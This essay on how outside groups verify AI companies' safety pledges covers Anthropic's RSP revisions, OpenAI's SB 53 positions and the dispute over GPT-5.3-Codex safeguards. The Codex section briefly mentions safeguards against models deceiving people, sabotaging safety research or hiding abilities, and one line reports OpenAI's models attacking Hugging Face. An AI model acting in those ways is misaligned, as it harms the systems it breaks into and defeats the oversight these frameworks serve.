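In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic would have broken this promise if it had trained or released a model beyond one of the policy's thresholds without the safeguards the policy then required. Dropping the promise before that point would count as withdrawing it rather than breaking it.

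Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not commit to following them unconditionally, although the old policy presented some of them as its own commitments. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

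Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped the policy would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, others would carry on, and it would lose its ability to study frontier models and its credibility when it talks about their risks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown.

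Outsiders can partly check Kaplan's reason. Some legislation already existed, since California's SB 53 was in force and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. But neither law requires every company to pause at a set level of danger, which is what Anthropic's argument depends on. Transformer objects that Anthropic says it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it means that it will not. The objection is fair because the company could have accepted the commercial cost.

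Karnofsky's reason is harder to check. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but only the internal assessments could show whether he is right. His argument also applies to laws. Any rule that makes an honest finding burdensome for a company creates the same pressure, unless somebody outside the company does the assessing.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The earlier versions of the policy are the best place to look for an answer. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. By version 2.2, the company had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. So the exception had widened before the pledge itself went. Some critics recall employees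 telling them privately that the policy was a firm commitment, but a checker can't test conversations that left no record.

Neither Transformer nor Gallagher claims that Anthropic passed a threshold without the required safeguards while the old pledge applied, so "withdrawn" fits the evidence better than "broken". The withdrawal is still serious, because a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic gave up its promise as that became a real prospect. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

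A checker also has to keep the entry up to date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April, and by 8 July the company was on version 3.4. Anyone who quotes "the RSP" without a version number may be quoting a rule that no longer applies.

### OpenAI's support for regulation

In August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI also wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins to other computer systems, while still training or evaluating them.

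OpenAI itself took this policy position. Letters and testimony in favour of such rules would suggest that the company is sincere, but evidence that it was privately working to weaken them would count heavily against that. The table puts the statement beside some of OpenAI's earlier positions and keeps the personal donations of its president, Greg Brockman, separate.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
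|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, for OpenAI | Told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed California's SB 1047, saying the federal government should regulate frontier models |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman, for OpenAI | Told a Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Wrote to California's governor to argue for fewer state requirements |
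| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman, as private donors | Gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 in 2025 seem to conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the bill. Transformer reported in December 2025 that no individual AI company had overtly opposed it. Both could be right if OpenAI pressed the governor for lighter state rules without formally opposing the bill. A careful checker would describe the letter and link to it. California's lobbying reports help less because they list the bills a company lobbied on but need not state which side it took.

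Outside groups should be equally careful when checking Anthropic. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That can't be true of Anthropic for every such law, because it endorsed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections.

The record shows that OpenAI's position has moved several times, but not that its 2026 request was insincere. OpenAI can want models monitored during training and still oppose needing the government's permission to release them. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier and the company may have learned from that. It may also have wanted to reassure regulators and investors.

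Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI by raising its competitors' costs. OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter, warning that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". However, new rules that kept SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups, so Kimura's worry depends largely on legislators extending the rules to smaller companies. He also accepts that the rules could be both necessary and good for OpenAI.

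When California's legislature considers a bill with the rules OpenAI requested, the company's lobbying will be better evidence of its position than the post was. Its lobbyists could support the bill, or they could clearly contradict the post by asking for amendments that remove the monitoring requirement.

Brockman's donations don't belong in this comparison because the filings list him and his wife, not OpenAI, as the donors. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane's role in setting up the super PAC is more relevant to the company's conduct. It needs a separate entry with its own evidence, including evidence of whether he acted for OpenAI or for himself.

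### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Nolan, the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch, which would have broken both OpenAI's own rules and the law.

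OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the new model's safety report had clarified it. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

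In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI states that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher points out that 29 pages in, the company acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. This supports both sides' arguments. OpenAI did tell readers how it interpreted the rule, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide a breach. But the Midas Project is right that a company should clarify an unclear rule before relying on it, because a framework hardly restrains a developer that can reinterpret it in the same document that announces a launch.

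Three outside readers found the wording clear and disagreed with OpenAI: Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi. All three often criticise the company, and Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so their agreement is less persuasive than that of three neutral lawyers would be. The state Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

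Outsiders may never be able to settle such a dispute. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of information that a reviewer could use: how a company intends to govern itself, how it puts its policies into practice, what staff actually do, and how its models and technical systems work. The Midas Project could use only published documents, which mostly belong to the first kind. A reviewer with inside access could read the internal tests of the model's autonomy and interview the people who judged them.

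Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. OpenAI could win the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and still have a framework that leaves out necessary safeguards.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 100% if it covers it in exemplary detail.

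Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, since nuclear plants have had decades to develop their rules. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies therefore can't dismiss all the missing commitments as impractical, because competitors have already made many of them.

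The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. A company would score well for an excellent framework that it ignored, and careful staff would not make up for a vague one. This explains why Meta (21%) finished just above Google DeepMind (20%), although other ratings put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues found Meta's commitments more explicit and Google's wording more discretionary. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its first place does not apply to version 3.0.

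SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this in a footnote. Its scores are easier to challenge than most other groups' judgements because it includes quotations and reasons for all 780 of them, so a sceptical reader can check whether G42 got easy marks.

Scoring also corrects a weakness in tracking broken promises. If outsiders only publicised broken promises, companies would learn to make vaguer ones, such as saying they "may consider" pausing, which commits them to nothing. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework. They mark down discretionary language, so vague commitments lower a company's score.

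Some companies have published no framework for handling severe risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish one, and others joined later. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) carries the Midas Project's announcement that companies were not following through. Stelling and colleagues still counted six companies, including Mistral, that had made the promise but published nothing.

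### When a false claim breaks the law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among several changes that weakened the bill. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

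Suppose a company announces that it ran every test its framework requires, but one team skipped a test. The exception would probably protect the statement if the team had told the executives that the work was complete and they had no reason to doubt it, but it would not if the executives knew about the missing test.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only what a company says. It does not cover a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's sincere reading of its framework could therefore protect its claim to have complied, but not the launch itself.

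Abandoning a promise doesn't make it a false statement, so Anthropic would have broken the ban on false statements only if it had misled people about what it was doing or intended to do. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their framework within 30 days. This probably didn't apply to the new RSP, because Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53. But lying about following the RSP could still be illegal, since the ban covers any materially misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

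Consumer-protection law covers more, because it applies to companies of every size and to risks that are far from catastrophic. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that the state's laws against false advertising could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. An AI company's claims about its safety testing look similar if it makes them to win customers. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, accusing them of profiting from ChatGPT despite knowing that it was dangerous. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true. A company's position on a bill is much less likely to count as advertising, so consumer law would rarely punish hypocrisy about regulation.

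Securities law covers false statements to investors, but courts disregard vague assurances. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit based on an insurer's general statements about its commitment to following the rules. A lawsuit over an AI company's statement that "we take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason. Investors could have a case over a specific statement, such as "we completed all the tests in our framework", if it was false, the executives knew it and the investors lost money as a result.

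### Funders, allies and tax rules

Groups that check AI companies often take money from people who want stricter rules, or campaign for such rules themselves. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and then took a public position on whether OpenAI had broken it. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of "blatant hypocrisy" over its arguments in a lawsuit. None of this makes their findings wrong, and the wording of a framework is the same whoever quotes it. But a group's sympathies can affect which companies it examines and how generously it reads an ambiguous sentence.

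The same is true of groups with industry money. If an organisation funded by an AI investor published a report on broken promises by safety advocates, readers would want to know about the funding, but they should still look at the evidence.

Tax law also limits what American charities can publish. Those under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and a charity that does can lose its tax exemption. It may say at any time that a company broke a promise about safety testing, and it may publish a neutral guide to how all the candidates voted. But it would seriously risk its exemption if, a week before an election, it ran an article urging readers to reject a senator because AI executives had funded her campaign. Some organisations use a separate 501(c)(4) group for election work, although readers may then find it harder to see the charity as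 neutral.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and warning letters

A company that considers an accusation false can sue for defamation. In the United States, a prominent AI company would usually have to prove that the group knew its statement was false or seriously doubted it. Groups are safest when they publish the evidence and present their conclusion as an interpretation of it. "The framework requires this safeguard, the safety report describes a launch without it, and we think that breaks the law" is much easier to defend than "OpenAI is a criminal company". California and many other states let defendants ask a judge to dismiss weak suits over speech on public issues early, and defendants who succeed can often recover their legal costs. Even so, a small group may drop an accurate story because it can't afford to defend a suit.

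OpenAI put a different kind of pressure on several nonprofits in 2025. While defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, it subpoenaed documents from groups that had criticised its plan to restructure. Fortune (2025) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that someone came to his door in Oklahoma with a demand for every message and document he had about OpenAI's governance and investors. Calvin, whose organisation was campaigning for SB 53, said that OpenAI also wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees.

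Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask about a connection, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, but that doesn't justify requests as broad as the ones Johnston and Calvin describe. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would gladly have answered that Musk did not. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accused the company of intimidation in its policy work.

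Intimidation is difficult to prove because lawyers often ask for far more than they need. Whatever the motive, a small group that receives a subpoena has to hire a lawyer and search its files. By June 2026 the court had thrown out Musk's claims, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), but the nonprofits had already spent time on the subpoenas.

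AIWI has confirmed that it received a cease-and-desist letter during its Publish Your Policies campaign, but has not named the company that sent it. The letter was only a demand, which AIWI could ignore unless a court later ordered otherwise. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that the letter came after the campaign had asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. He said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch, and that he was comfortable with his legal position.

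Koch did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. That may have been sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check his account or ask the company for its side. It also leaves every AI company that AIWI contacted under slight suspicion.

### Rules for groups that check claims

A group should list its significant donors and put any relevant connection next to the finding it might affect, as SaferAI did with G42, though preferably not in a footnote. It should also disclose its staff's shares in AI companies and any bills it has sponsored. OpenAI's question about who funds its critics was reasonable, and a group that has already published the answer is better placed to resist a broad subpoena. Donors who need anonymity can give to organisations that don't judge companies.

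Outside groups should apply the same test to every organisation, including those they agree with. If a group calls Anthropic's abandoned pledge "withdrawn", it should use the same word when Google or xAI drops a promise in similar circumstances. If a safety-backed super PAC says it relies on small donors, the group should check that against the PAC's filings as carefully as it checks Leading the Future's claim to have raised $125 million. Removing company names from extracts before a second person scores them can help limit favouritism, though an expert may recognise some of the wording.

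A public database should contain only material that readers can look up for themselves. Confidential messages from insiders belong in a separate system that few people can open, and the group should not collect names it doesn't need. Companies may seek these records, as Calvin says OpenAI did when it asked for his messages with its former employees. Laws that let journalists protect their sources may not cover an advocacy group. The group has to decide in advance what it will keep, because it can't lawfully delete anything once a subpoena arrives.

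Outside groups can use tips to decide where to look. Suppose an engineer tells a group that her company quietly raised a danger threshold in its framework two days before a launch. The group can compare its archived copies of the framework, find the change and publish both versions without mentioning her. Before publishing, it should ask her how many people knew about the change, because the company might identify her from the subject alone. If only three people knew, the group could wait and include the change in a regular review of every company's framework.

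If the archived copies show no change, the group should not publish the accusation on her word alone. It can suggest that she see a lawyer about going to the Attorney General, who can demand internal documents that the group has no power to obtain.
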